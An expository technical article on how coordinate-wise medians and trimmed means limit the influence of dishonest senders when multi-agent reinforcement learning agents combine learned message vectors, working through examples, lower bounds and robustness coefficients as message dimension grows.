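# Medians and trimmed means of learned messages: how the error depends on message dimension

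## What do a median and a trimmed mean do to a set of messages?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent usually sees only part of its surroundings, so designers often let the agents send one another messages. In many of these systems, designers don't specify what the messages contain. Each message is a vector of d numbers that the sender's neural network computes from the sender's observations, and training adjusts the network so that these numbers help the teammates who receive them.

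The receiver then has to combine several such vectors into one. If a teammate has broken down, or an attacker controls it, the combined vector can be badly wrong. The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean are two simple rules that limit the harm a few bad senders can do. Both treat each of the d positions separately, so how well they work depends a good deal on message length.

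### How receivers combine messages

The simplest way to combine messages is to average them. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, built CommNet, a network in which each of J agents receives the mean of its J − 1 teammates' vectors. Averaging is smooth, so the training signal can pass back from the receiver's action to the senders' networks, which is how the senders learn to send useful messages.

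*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the plain mean with attention, a weighted average whose weights the receiver recomputes at every step. Each sender transmits a short "signature" with its message. The receiver produces a query vector from its own memory, takes the dot product of the query with each signature, and applies a softmax to the results, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. A sender whose signature matches the query gets a large weight. In the StarCraft battles of *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026), attention won consistently on a particularly hard scenario, but the plain mean did about as well on two others once messages could travel enough hops between agents.

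All of this assumes honest teammates. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, a study of traffic-signal control, points out that learned communication "creates a trust problem" because trained agents may route information through a teammate that has become faulty or adversarial. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, model this threat in a team of N agents, where each receiver gets N − 1 messages. An attacker may replace fewer than half of them with anything, and the receiver does not know which ones.

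Let n be the number of messages received, f the largest number that may be dishonest, and ε = f/n the dishonest fraction. We call a message dishonest whether the cause is a broken sensor, a hacked teammate or a tampered channel, since the receiver sees only the vector that arrives.

A single dishonest sender can move a plain mean anywhere. If the other n − 1 messages sum to S, the sender can make the mean equal any target t by sending nt − S. A sender that does not know S cannot hit t exactly, but it can still push the mean as far as it likes by sending a large enough message. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that steers by the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates report, which an attacker can mislead by reporting extreme coordinates. A plain sum has the same weakness. Attention does not obviously help either, because the dishonest sender also chooses its own signature,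 and a signature with a large norm that points along the receiver's query will collect nearly all the weight.

A receiver can reject numbers outside some range. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), every message entry lies between −1 and 1. If a receiver of five messages enforced that range, one dishonest sender could shift each entry of the mean by at most 0.4. But the paper sets no limit on how far an attacker may alter a message, and not every system has a natural range to enforce. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) reports entries of roughly −4 to 4 in one version of its system and −10 to 10 in another, on the same task.

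### Both rules on five messages

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the standard definitions in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median of n vectors takes the ordinary median of each entry across the vectors. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values of each entry, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2b. Yin and colleagues use the fraction β = b/n instead of the count b.

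Take n = 5 messages of length d = 3 and set b = 1. Of the senders A to E, only E is dishonest.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| E (dishonest) | 103 | −45 | 5 |
| Average of A to D | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain mean of all five | 23 | −5 | 5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 3.67 | 4.33 | 5 |

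The usual measure of error is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each entry. The plain mean is √(20² + 10² + 0²) ≈ 22.4 from the average of the four honest messages, the median is √2 ≈ 1.4 away, and the trimmed mean is about 0.9 away.

The median (4, 4, 5) matches none of the messages. It takes its first entry from C, its second from A, and its third from E, the dishonest sender, whose 5 was the middle value. The trimmed mean drops A and E in the first entry, B and E in the second, and A and C in the third. Both rules treat each of the d entries separately, so they can discard an honest sender's value in some entries. Neither rule identifies the dishonest sender and removes its whole message.

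As long as fewer than half the messages are dishonest, the median of each entry lies between the smallest and largest honest values of that entry. If it lay above every honest value, the median and everything above it would be dishonest, and that is at least half of the messages. The trimmed mean has the same property when b, the number of values trimmed from each end, is at least f, the number of dishonest messages. If a dishonest value survives the trimming, b values at or above it have been removed. At most f − 1 of those are dishonest, so at least one honest value lies at or above the survivor. By the same argument, at least one honest value lies at or below it, so the mean of the surviving values also stays within the honest range.

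Within that range, the dishonest sender can still cause error without sending extreme numbers. Suppose E sends (5, 7, 8) instead. Each of these numbers also appears in some honest message, so no entry looks odd. The median becomes (4, 6, 7), which is off by √6 ≈ 2.4, the largest error any single message can cause in the median of this set. The trimmed mean is off by about 1.4, also its worst case. The plain mean comes to (3.4, 5.4, 5.6) and is off by only 0.8, the smallest error of the three. The median and the trimmed mean protect against extreme messages, but they add error in the ordinary case. Yin and colleagues point out that resisting dishonest senders is not enough, since a rule that always outputs zero is immune to all of them but useless.

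### Recovering which average?

The example measured every error from the honest average, (3, 5, 5), which is the mean of the messages that honest teammates sent at this step. Much of the theory instead assumes that honest messages are independent draws from some distribution, and measures a rule's error from the mean of that distribution, called the population mean.

Rules can rank differently depending on whether their error is measured from the honest average or the population mean. Suppose A to D were draws from a distribution whose mean is (4, 4, 4). The honest average then misses the population mean by √3 ≈ 1.7, while the median in the table misses it by 1, even though its inputs include a corrupted message. So the median is closer to the population mean than the honest average is, although it has an error when measured from the honest average. This is due to chance, which has a large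 effect with only four honest messages.

Both rules came into machine learning as ways to average gradients, where the natural target is the population mean. Yin and colleagues consider many worker machines that hold data from the same source. A master machine sends out a model's current parameters, each worker uses its own data to compute the direction in which to change them (the gradient), and the master combines the gradients. Honest workers all estimate the same quantity, the gradient of the expected loss over the whole distribution, and their gradients differ because of noise, so a median that discards some honest values discards mostly noise. There may also be many workers, since in federated learning they are the data owners' phones and personal computers, and the noise averages out when n is large. Yin and colleagues call the dishonest workers Byzantine, the usual computer science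 term for machines that may behave arbitrarily and may collude.

Teammates' messages differ because they see different things. In a traffic-junction task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most of their agents' communication vectors were close to zero. The rest fell into distinct clusters, and some of those clusters corresponded to one car being at a particular spot and another car braking. If four of five honest messages are near zero and the fifth is a warning, the plain mean keeps a fifth of the warning, which a receiver trained on plain means has learned to use, but the median removes almost all of it.

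For a receiver trained to read plain means, the average of the honest messages is the better target, and a theorem about the population mean concerns a slightly different quantity. A team trained with the median from the start might learn to send different messages, and then neither target is obviously right. The team's reward matters most in either case.

### How to describe the spread of the messages

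The tolerable error depends on how much the honest messages differ from one another. When each message is a single number, the variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) measures this spread. Vectors require a slightly more complex measure.

When d = 2, each message is a point in the plane. If the honest messages form a long, thin cloud running from lower left to upper right, the variance of their positions is large along the cloud's length and small across it. The covariance matrix is a table of numbers that gives the variance in every direction. Its diagonal holds the variance of each message entry, and its other cells record how much two entries rise and fall together.

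Suppose each entry of a message has variance 5 and the off-diagonal cells of the covariance matrix are 4. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is then 9, which is the variance along the cloud, its widest direction. The other eigenvalue is 1, the variance across the cloud. The trace is the sum of the diagonal, 5 + 5 = 10, and always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. It gives the total spread, which is the average squared distance of a message from the mean. Yin and colleagues call this quantity the "variance" of a vector.

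The effective rank is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, and it is roughly the number of directions the cloud fills. Here it is 10/9, about 1.1, so the cloud is nearly a line. A perfectly round cloud in d dimensions has effective rank d.

A coordinate-wise rule cannot detect some outliers that are obvious when this cloud is plotted. Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and a dishonest sender sends (3, −3). Each entry is only about 1.3 standard deviations from its mean, which is unremarkable. But measured across the cloud's narrow direction, the point is more than four standard deviations out, where honest messages hardly ever fall.

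If the n − f honest messages are independent draws, the expected squared distance between the two targets, their average and the population mean, is the trace of the distribution's covariance matrix divided by n − f. The distance between the targets is therefore typically half that between a single message and the population mean when there are four honest messages, and a tenth when there are a hundred.

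The four honest messages in the table have variances of 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5 in their three entries, so the trace of their covariance matrix is 11.5, and a typical honest message lies about 3.4 from the honest average. The plain mean's error of 22.4 is far larger than this distance, while the errors of the median and the trimmed mean are smaller than it.

### How many messages, and how long?

Published systems with learned messages are mostly small teams with vectors of moderate length.

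| Source | Task | Agents | Teammates' messages | Message length d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Choosing levers | 5 | 4 | 128 |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Traffic junction, standard | up to 10 | up to 9 | 50 |
| Das and colleagues | Finding an object in a 3D house | 4 | 3 | 32 |
| Das and colleagues | Traffic junction, hard | up to 20 | up to 19 | 32 |
| Pina and colleagues | Predator and prey | 4 | 3 | 10 |
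| Pina and colleagues | Traffic junction | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The lengths for Das and colleagues leave out the signature, which adds 16 numbers. Later work with these designs uses similar sizes. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, uses 64 numbers for CommNet messages and 32 for TarMAC messages.

In every row d exceeds n, by a factor of 32 in the lever game but only barely in the ten-agent junction of Pina and colleagues. Teams can be much larger, such as the 25 and 100 agents that Murimi studied, but a bigger team need not mean more messages per receiver. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, for example, also tried a version in which agents hear only those within a certain range. Designers could often choose a different message length too. On the hard traffic task, Das and colleagues found that a message of one number did almost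 as well as one of 64.

Language-model agents usually write to each other in text, but a line of work that grew quickly in 2025 and 2026 lets them exchange internal vectors directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods, gives 4,096 or more as the typical length of a hidden state, the vector that one layer of the model passes to the next. It mentions a Llama model with 4,096 numbers and a Qwen model with 5,120. Some methods add the sender's vector to the receiver's own, while others append it to the receiver's input or let the receiver attend to several senders. If five agents each sent one hidden state of 4,096 numbers, d would be about 800 times n. Pooling many senders in this way is still uncommon, and the survey lists auditable multi-sender aggregation among the combinations that remain unexplored.

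Yin and colleagues, working with gradients, had already warned that their error rates might not depend on d in the best possible way.

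## How fast does their error grow with the length of the message?

The worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the message dimension d. If a dishonest sender can move one entry of the result by some amount, the same message can move all d entries by that amount, which makes the total distance √d times larger. This multiplier, the dimension factor, can be calculated almost exactly for messages with normally distributed entries.

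### One entry

Suppose a receiver gets a very large number of messages. In a single entry, the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a share ε of all the values is dishonest. With this many messages, the honest average and the population mean are both 0, so it doesn't matter yet which one the receiver is estimating.

The dishonest senders place all their values far to the right. The median m is the point with half of all values below it, and only honest values lie below it. Let Φ(m) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below m. Since the honest values are a share 1 − ε of the total,

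(1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2.

For ε = 0.2 this gives Φ(m) = 0.625 and m ≈ 0.32.

A trimmed mean that cuts 20% from each side removes the top fifth of the values, which are the dishonest ones, and the bottom fifth, which are all honest and make up a quarter of the honest values. It then averages the remaining honest values, those above −0.67, and gets about 0.42. So the trimmed mean can remove every dishonest value and still be wrong, because the honest values it removes all come from one side.

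The worst attack on either rule is for dishonest senders to push every value they send far to one side. Both rules sort the values and then average one or more positions in the sorted list. Raising one value while the others stay fixed can't lower the value at any position in that list, so it can't lower the output. A dishonest sender trying to raise the output therefore never does worse by sending a larger value, though it gains nothing more once its value passes the largest honest one. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (2018) uses the same fact about the median as a step in a proof.

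The shift depends on the dishonest share as follows, with the trimmed mean cutting a share ε from each side.

| Dishonest share ε | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the median | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Shift of the trimmed mean | 0.027 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.09 |

For small ε the median moves by about 1.25ε. The trimmed mean moves further because the honest values it drops are the most extreme ones on their side. Its shift is about 1.1 times the median's at ε = 0.4 and about twice the median's at ε = 0.01.

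### Every entry at once

If the dishonest senders do the same in all d entries and each entry is off by 0.32, the distance is √(d × 0.32²) = 0.32√d, because squared errors add across entries. This holds however the entries are correlated, since the calculation uses only the distribution of each entry by itself.

The same push works on a small team. Suppose one of five messages is dishonest and has very large values in every entry. The median of each entry is then the third smallest of the four honest values, which averages 0.30 for standard normal draws. The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops the dishonest value and the smallest honest one. The expected sum of the four honest values is zero and the smallest averages about −1.03, so the other three sum to 1.03 on average and their mean is 0.34.

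| Size of the shift | d = 16 | d = 64 | d = 256 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, many messages, ε = 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 20 |
| Trimmed mean, many messages, ε = 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 27 |
| Median, five messages, one dishonest | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 19 |
| Trimmed mean, five messages, one dishonest | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 22 |

If two of the five are dishonest, they can make the median of each entry the largest of the three honest values. This shifts each entry by 0.85 on average, so at d = 64 the whole message shifts by a Euclidean distance of about 6.8.

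For the team of five, these figures give only the systematic part of the error, which is the average displacement that the dishonest sender causes, and chance adds more. At d = 64, the average of four honest messages is typically 4.0 away from the population mean even without an attack. Under the attack, the median is typically 5.4 away and the trimmed mean 5.0. Their distances from the honest average are about 3.6 and 3.0. The trimmed mean has a larger systematic shift than the median but a smaller total error, because it averages three values while the median uses one. All of these distances also grow as √d.

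A sender that sees the honest messages first can do more damage, since it can choose in each entry whichever direction does more harm.

### Why the dishonest message need not look strange

A message full of enormous numbers is easy to reject. But the attack loses little if the sender keeps its numbers ordinary.

Suppose d = 64 and every entry of a dishonest message is 1. Each entry is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of honest values are higher. The message's distance from the mean is also ordinary. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025), from a course that covers robust statistics, shows that the squared distance of a Gaussian message from its mean stays close to d. An honest message of length 64 is therefore usually between 6.6 and 9.4 from the mean, and the message of ones is exactly 8 away. A receiver that discards messages too far from the mean must set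 its threshold at √d or more, or it will discard honest messages, and dishonest messages can fall just within that threshold.

With many messages and ε = 0.2, dishonest messages made of ones move the median by the full 0.32 per entry, because a dishonest value has its full effect as long as it lies above the point where the median ends up. They move the trimmed mean by 0.31 instead of 0.42. In the team of five, they move the median by 0.26 per entry instead of 0.30, for a total of 2.1 at d = 64.

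The entries of the message of ones sum to 64, which is eight standard deviations from the mean, since the sum of an honest message's 64 entries has a standard deviation of 8. A coordinate-wise rule never computes such a sum, but spectral filtering removes messages that are outliers along a direction that combines many entries.

The receiver also has to know which combination to check, because the dishonest sender could have used any pattern of plus and minus ones. An honest message is also about eight standard deviations out along its own direction. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) say the key conceptual difficulty is that outliers in high dimensions can't be identified one by one, even when together they move the mean a long way.

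### The best that any rule could do

Some error is unavoidable, because dishonest senders can make two different situations look the same. Suppose honest messages are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and 20% of messages are dishonest. In situation A the honest mean is 0, and in situation B it is a point 0.64 away. The two honest distributions overlap enough that in A the dishonest senders can send exactly the messages that B would produce in excess of A, and in B they can do the reverse. The receiver then sees the same mixture in both cases, however many messages arrive, so its estimate is at least 0.32 from one of the two means.

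The distance 0.64 comes from a general condition in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015). Arbitrary contamination can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.2 the limit is 0.25, which two Gaussians of unit variance reach when their means are 0.64 apart.

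That floor of 0.32 equals the median's shift for a single number. The two match exactly for every ε below one half because both calculations lead to the same equation. So when d = 1, no rule has a smaller worst case than the median. Peter Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias among rules that shift along with the data (see Adrover and Ruiz, 2025, *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*). *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the median's error also grows at the best possible rate as the dishonest share approaches one half.

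The lower bound on the error doesn't change with d, because the overlap of two such Gaussians depends only on the distance between their means. At d = 64 the bound is still 0.32, while the coordinate-wise median can be off by 2.5.

Tukey's median, which chooses the deepest point among the messages, gets near the floor at every d. A point's depth is the smallest share of messages on either side of any flat cut through it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). With ε = 0.2 the true mean has a depth of at least 0.4, since any cut through it leaves half of the honest 80% on each side. For a point at distance r from the mean, one cut leaves on the far side only a share Φ(−r) of the honest messages, plus at most all of the dishonest ones, so the point's depth is at most 0.8Φ(−r) + 0.2. To be as deep as the true mean it needs Φ(−r) ≥ 0.25, which means r ≤ 0.67. This limit doesn't depend on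 d, so with enough messages Tukey's median stays within 0.67 of the mean at any length. The coordinate-wise median has a better worst case up to d = 4 and a worse one from d = 5 on.

Chen and colleagues prove the general version of this comparison. For Gaussian messages, the worst-case squared error of the coordinate-wise median is of order d/n or dε², whichever is larger. For Tukey's median it is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger, and no rule can improve on that order. The term d/n is ordinary sampling noise, which is present even when all senders are honest. The number of outliers a rule can tolerate before its error exceeds the order of the sampling noise is of order √n for the coordinate-wise median and √(dn) for Tukey's median. With 10,000 messages of length 64, that is roughly 100 against 800, ignoring constants.

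The first of two obstacles to using Tukey's median is that it is hard to compute. Diakonikolas and Kane note that finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. The survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) adds that the error due to contamination grows with the dimension for all the multivariate medians that are easy to compute, and that this slowed progress in the field for decades.

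The second obstacle, more serious for a small team, is that reaching the dimension-free floor takes many messages. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, give the best possible error for Gaussian messages as order ε + √(d/n), so n has to be of order d/ε² before the ε term matters. For d = 64 and ε = 0.2, that is about 1,600 messages. With five messages, √(d/n) is 3.6, far above the floor of 0.32.

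Tukey's median also stops being robust when d is at least n + 1. *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) points out that every point in the region spanned by the messages then has the same depth, and Tukey's median coincides with the plain mean, which offers no protection. Every published system in the previous section's table meets this condition.

### Messages with occasional large values

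Gaussian entries are rarely far from their mean, but learned messages may have more extreme values. A weaker assumption is bounded covariance, meaning that the variance is at most 1 in every direction. Under this assumption, the best possible error rises from order ε to order √ε.

To see why, suppose that an entry is usually 0 but takes the value 1/√ε with probability ε. Its mean is √ε and its variance is 1 − ε. Now suppose instead that honest senders always send 0 and the dishonest share ε sends 1/√ε. The receiver sees the same thing in both cases, so, as with warnings, it can't tell a teammate that reports something rare from one that lies. But the honest mean is √ε in the first case and 0 in the second. With ε = 0.2 and five messages, the receiver typically gets four zeros and one 2.24. The honest mean is either 0.45 or 0, so any rule is wrong by at least 0.22 in one of the cases.

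Now suppose that all d entries behave this way independently. A trimmed mean that cuts a share ε from the top removes nearly all of the rare values, so its output is close to 0 in every entry, while the mean is √ε. The total error is √(εd), or 3.6 at d = 64, even if everyone is honest. Diakonikolas and Kane show that a trimmed mean in one dimension has error of at most order √ε under bounded variance, so the worst-case error over d entries is also of order √(εd).

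The median does worse than √(εd) here. If an entry equals 2.04 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, its variance is 1 and its mean is 0.82, but its median is 0. So the coordinate-wise median can have an error of order √d even when every sender is honest. Its ε√d rate depends on the honest values being distributed symmetrically around their mean, as they are for a Gaussian.

The table gives the rates for a large number of messages. The best possible orders in the second column come from *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025). The other two columns follow from applying the one-entry results to each of the d entries. "Sub-Gaussian" means that large values are no more common than under a normal distribution.

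| Honest messages, variance at most 1 in every direction | Best possible | Coordinate-wise median | Coordinate-wise trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | ε | ε√d | ε√(d log(1/ε)) |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√(log(1/ε)) | up to √d | ε√(d log(1/ε)) |
| Bounded covariance only | √ε | up to √d | √(εd) |

All these errors are absolute distances. Whether they are large compared with the spread of the honest messages depends on the effective rank.

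### The rates of Yin and colleagues

The best-known guarantees for the two rules in machine learning come from Yin and colleagues, who used the rules to combine gradients from n workers. Each worker averages its gradient over its own k data points, so the gradient gets less noisy as k grows.

For the median, Yin and colleagues assume that the gradient of a single data point has a total variance of at most V², summed over all entries, and that no entry is too skewed (S is the bound on the skewness). The error of the combined gradient is then, up to constants, at most

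V × (ε/√k + √(d log(·)/(nk)) + S/k),

where log(·) is a logarithmic factor. The dimension factor is partly hidden in V. In the linear regression example that Yin and colleagues work out, V grows as √d, so the first term is ε√d/√k, which matches the calculation above. The last term is there because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and it shrinks with k because averages over more data are less skewed.

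The bound for the trimmed mean needs a stronger assumption, that each entry is sub-exponential (very large values are exponentially rare). The receiver must also know an upper limit on the dishonest share ε, since the trimmed share β must be at least ε. The error is then at most of order d × (β/√k + 1/√(nk)), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound grows as d, although the exact calculation for Gaussian values gives √d. The difference probably comes from the covering argument used to make the bound hold at every parameter setting that training might reach, even when the dishonest workers adapt to everything they see.

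No algorithm can guarantee an error below order ε/√k + √(d/(nk)). The median and the trimmed mean match this bound's dependence on ε, n and k, apart from the median's skewness term, but not its dependence on d. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, write out the dependence on d and conclude that these two rules are preferable when d is small, and a form of spectral filtering is preferable when d is large.

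These theorems say little about a team of five. A teammate's message is one draw and not an average over many data points, so k = 1. The median theorem requires

ε + √(d log(·)/(n(1 − ε))) + 0.47 S/√k < 1/2.

For Gaussian values S is about 1.6, so with k = 1 the third term alone is 0.76 and the condition fails. The second term is also too large. With four honest messages of length 64, it is 4 times the square root of the logarithm, and the number of honest senders would have to exceed 256 times the logarithm for it to fall below one half. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such condition, but its bound includes a full factor of d and an unstated constant.

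The experiments of Yin and colleagues are more encouraging. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits with ten workers, one of which had every label y replaced by 9 − y. The classifier reached 94.3% accuracy with no faulty worker. With the faulty worker, it reached 77.3% using the plain mean, 87.4% using the median and 90.7% using the trimmed mean. The gradient has one entry for every weight, so d was far larger than n, and the median and trimmed mean still recovered much of the lost accuracy. But mislabelled data is a much milder attack than the one behind the √d rate, in which the faulty gradient is chosen to lie on the harmful side in every entry.

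## Does the growth remain when error is compared with the spread of the honest messages?

The error of the median and the trimmed mean does not grow with message length relative to the total spread of the honest messages over all directions. It can still grow relative to the spread in the widest single direction, although in a small team the number of messages limits how much.

Two papers on distributed training seem to contradict each other. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean that do not depend on the message dimension d. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026), which concerns loss functions whose curvature may grow with gradient size, gives the median a bound with a factor of √d. Both papers measure error from the average of the honest messages and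 compare it with the spread of those messages.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n messages and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones,

(distance of the output from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of an honest message from the honest average).

The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and a smaller κ is better. The bound has to hold for every choice of n − f messages because the receiver doesn't know which senders are honest. It requires no assumption about how the messages arise, such as independence or a Gaussian distribution, so a bound on κ applies to a team of five, whereas the theorems of Yin and colleagues require far more messages.

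The average on the right-hand side is the trace of the honest messages' covariance matrix. Its square root, which we call the honest spread, is the typical distance of an honest message from the honest average. The honest spread was about 3.4 in the first example with five senders. A rule's error is at most √κ times the honest spread.

For a coordinate-wise rule, a κ that works for single numbers also works for vectors of any length. If the squared error in each entry is at most κ times the variance of the honest values in that entry, then summing over the d entries shows that the squared Euclidean distance is at most κ times the trace of their covariance matrix.

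The dimension now enters the inequality through the honest spread. The trace has d terms, so the spread grows as √d if every entry varies by a similar amount. The next table uses the team of five from the previous section, with four honest messages of standard normal entries and one dishonest message with very large values in every entry.

| | d = 16 | d = 64 | d = 256 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
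| Honest spread | 3.5 | 6.9 | 14 | 55 |
| Median's distance from the honest average | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 29 |
| Trimmed mean's distance from the honest average | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 24 |
| Median's distance ÷ honest spread | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Trimmed mean's distance ÷ honest spread | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

So the √d growth in the previous section and the dimension-free bounds of Allouah and colleagues are both correct, and they describe the same errors.

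### Where the factor of √d in the 2026 paper comes from

Bolatov and colleagues drop the squares on both sides of the definition, so that it requires the error to be at most κ times the average distance of an honest message from the honest average. They then add up the same entry-by-entry bound. Without squares, this gives sums of absolute values, which they must convert back into Euclidean distances. The conversion introduces the √d, because the sum of a vector's absolute entries can be up to √d times its Euclidean length.

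Bolatov and colleagues describe the factor as a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules under definitions without squares. But the definition doesn't require it, because a different last step avoids the conversion:

1. For each honest message, write down the vector of its absolute deviations from the honest average, entry by entry. The length of this vector is the message's distance from the honest average.
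2. The bound on single numbers means that each entry of the rule's error is at most κ times the same entry in the average of these deviation vectors.
3. The length of the error is therefore at most κ times the length of the average deviation vector.
4. By the triangle inequality, the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, which is the average distance in the definition.

The √d factor is gone, and the median has the coefficient 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)), the same one Bolatov and colleagues prove for the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the messages). For five messages with one dishonest, this is 2.7 at any message length, while their stated bound for the median gives 21 at d = 64. The √d factor also weakens their main theorem, because the level that training may not get below is proportional to κ.

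Their own experiments show no sign of a real gap between the two rules. They trained a language model with about 400,000 parameters, so √d is about 630, on 20 workers, three of them dishonest. In one attack, the dishonest workers sent the honest average plus one standard deviation in every entry, much like the message of ones in the previous section. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended at 10.66 with a coordinate-wise rule and 10.59 with the geometric median. This is weak evidence, because the attack was not designed to be the worst possible and the server also averaged neighbouring vectors before applying either rule.

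In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023) compare the error with the distance of the farthest honest message. Their summary table gives the median a constant with no d in it, but their derivation contains a factor equal to the smaller of 2√(n − f) and √d, which they take from an earlier analysis. This factor is also unnecessary. The farthest honest message is at least as far out as a typical one, so any bound in terms of the honest spread still holds when this larger distance replaces the spread.

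### How large is κ?

The table gives the constants that Allouah and colleagues prove, and their values for five messages, one of them dishonest. It covers the two coordinate-wise rules, the geometric median and Krum. Krum outputs the received message with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest messages (counting itself). The last column gives the true worst case, derived below.

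| Rule | Proven bound on κ | κ for n = 5, f = 1 | Error in honest spreads, from that bound | True worst case, in honest spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, b = f | 6 × f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 | 2.7 | at least 1 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8 | 2.8 | at least 1 |
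| Any rule | at least f/(n − 2f) | at least 0.33 | | at least 0.58 |

The bottom row follows from an example with five messages of one number each, four 0s and a 1, and at most one dishonest sender. If the dishonest sender sent the 1, the honest messages have no spread, so a rule with any finite κ must output exactly 0. But the dishonest sender may instead have sent a 0. The honest messages are then 0, 0, 0 and 1, with average 1/4 and variance 3/16. The output 0 has a squared error of 1/16, a third of the variance, so κ is at least 1/3 and the error can reach √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 of the honest spread. With f messages at 1 and the other n − f at 0, the same steps give κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

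If the receiver gets four 0s and a 1, it could output 1/8, which is never off by more than 1/8. But that output would be wrong even when the honest messages are the four 0s, and no finite κ allows any error when the honest messages all agree.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean with b = f reaches this lower bound, so no rule has a better worst case on this measure, and the constant proven for it is larger than necessary. With five messages, one of them dishonest, we can shift the numbers so that the honest average is 0. If the dishonest value is the largest, the rule drops it and the smallest honest value, −s. The other three honest values sum to s, so the output is s/3. For a given variance v, s is largest when those three values are equal, which gives s = √(3v). The error is therefore at most √(v/3), or 0.58 standard deviations. The same argument gives κ = f/(n − 2f) for every n and f, and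 summing over the entries extends it to every d.

The median's error relative to the honest spread is largest when the honest messages split evenly between two values. Suppose two honest messages are −1 and two are 1, so the honest average is 0 and the honest spread is 1. If the dishonest sender sends 1, the median becomes 1, which is one honest spread from the average. With five messages, the error can't exceed one honest spread. The median is at most the third smallest honest value. If that value is c above the average, the two largest honest values sum to at least 2c and the two smallest to at most −2c, measured from the average, so the variance is at least c². The trimmed mean of the same five messages is 1/3.

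Learned messages may well produce such ties, since Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their learned messages fall into clusters. A larger team doesn't remove the problem for the median. With 50 honest messages at −1, 50 at 1 and one dishonest sender, the dishonest sender still decides the median, and the error is still as large as the spread of the honest messages. The trimmed mean's worst-case error with 101 messages is about 0.10. Allouah and colleagues use ties of this kind to prove that κ stays above a fixed constant for the median, the geometric median and Krum, however small the dishonest share.

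Dong and colleagues show that taking more steps doesn't remove the error either. In their example, one honest participant pulls a shared estimate towards σ, another pulls it towards −σ, and a dishonest one copies the first at every step. The estimate stays at σ although 0 would be best, and the accumulated extra loss after T steps is σ²T/2.

If two of the five messages are dishonest, the trimmed mean with b = 2 is the median. Its κ again matches the lower bound, which is now 2, so the error can be 1.4 times the honest spread.

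### Mixing the messages first

Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing for rules whose κ does not shrink as the share of dishonest senders falls. The receiver replaces each message with the average of its n − f nearest messages, including itself, and then applies the median or another rule to these averages. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combined rule's coefficient is at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1), which is small when only a small share of the senders is dishonest.

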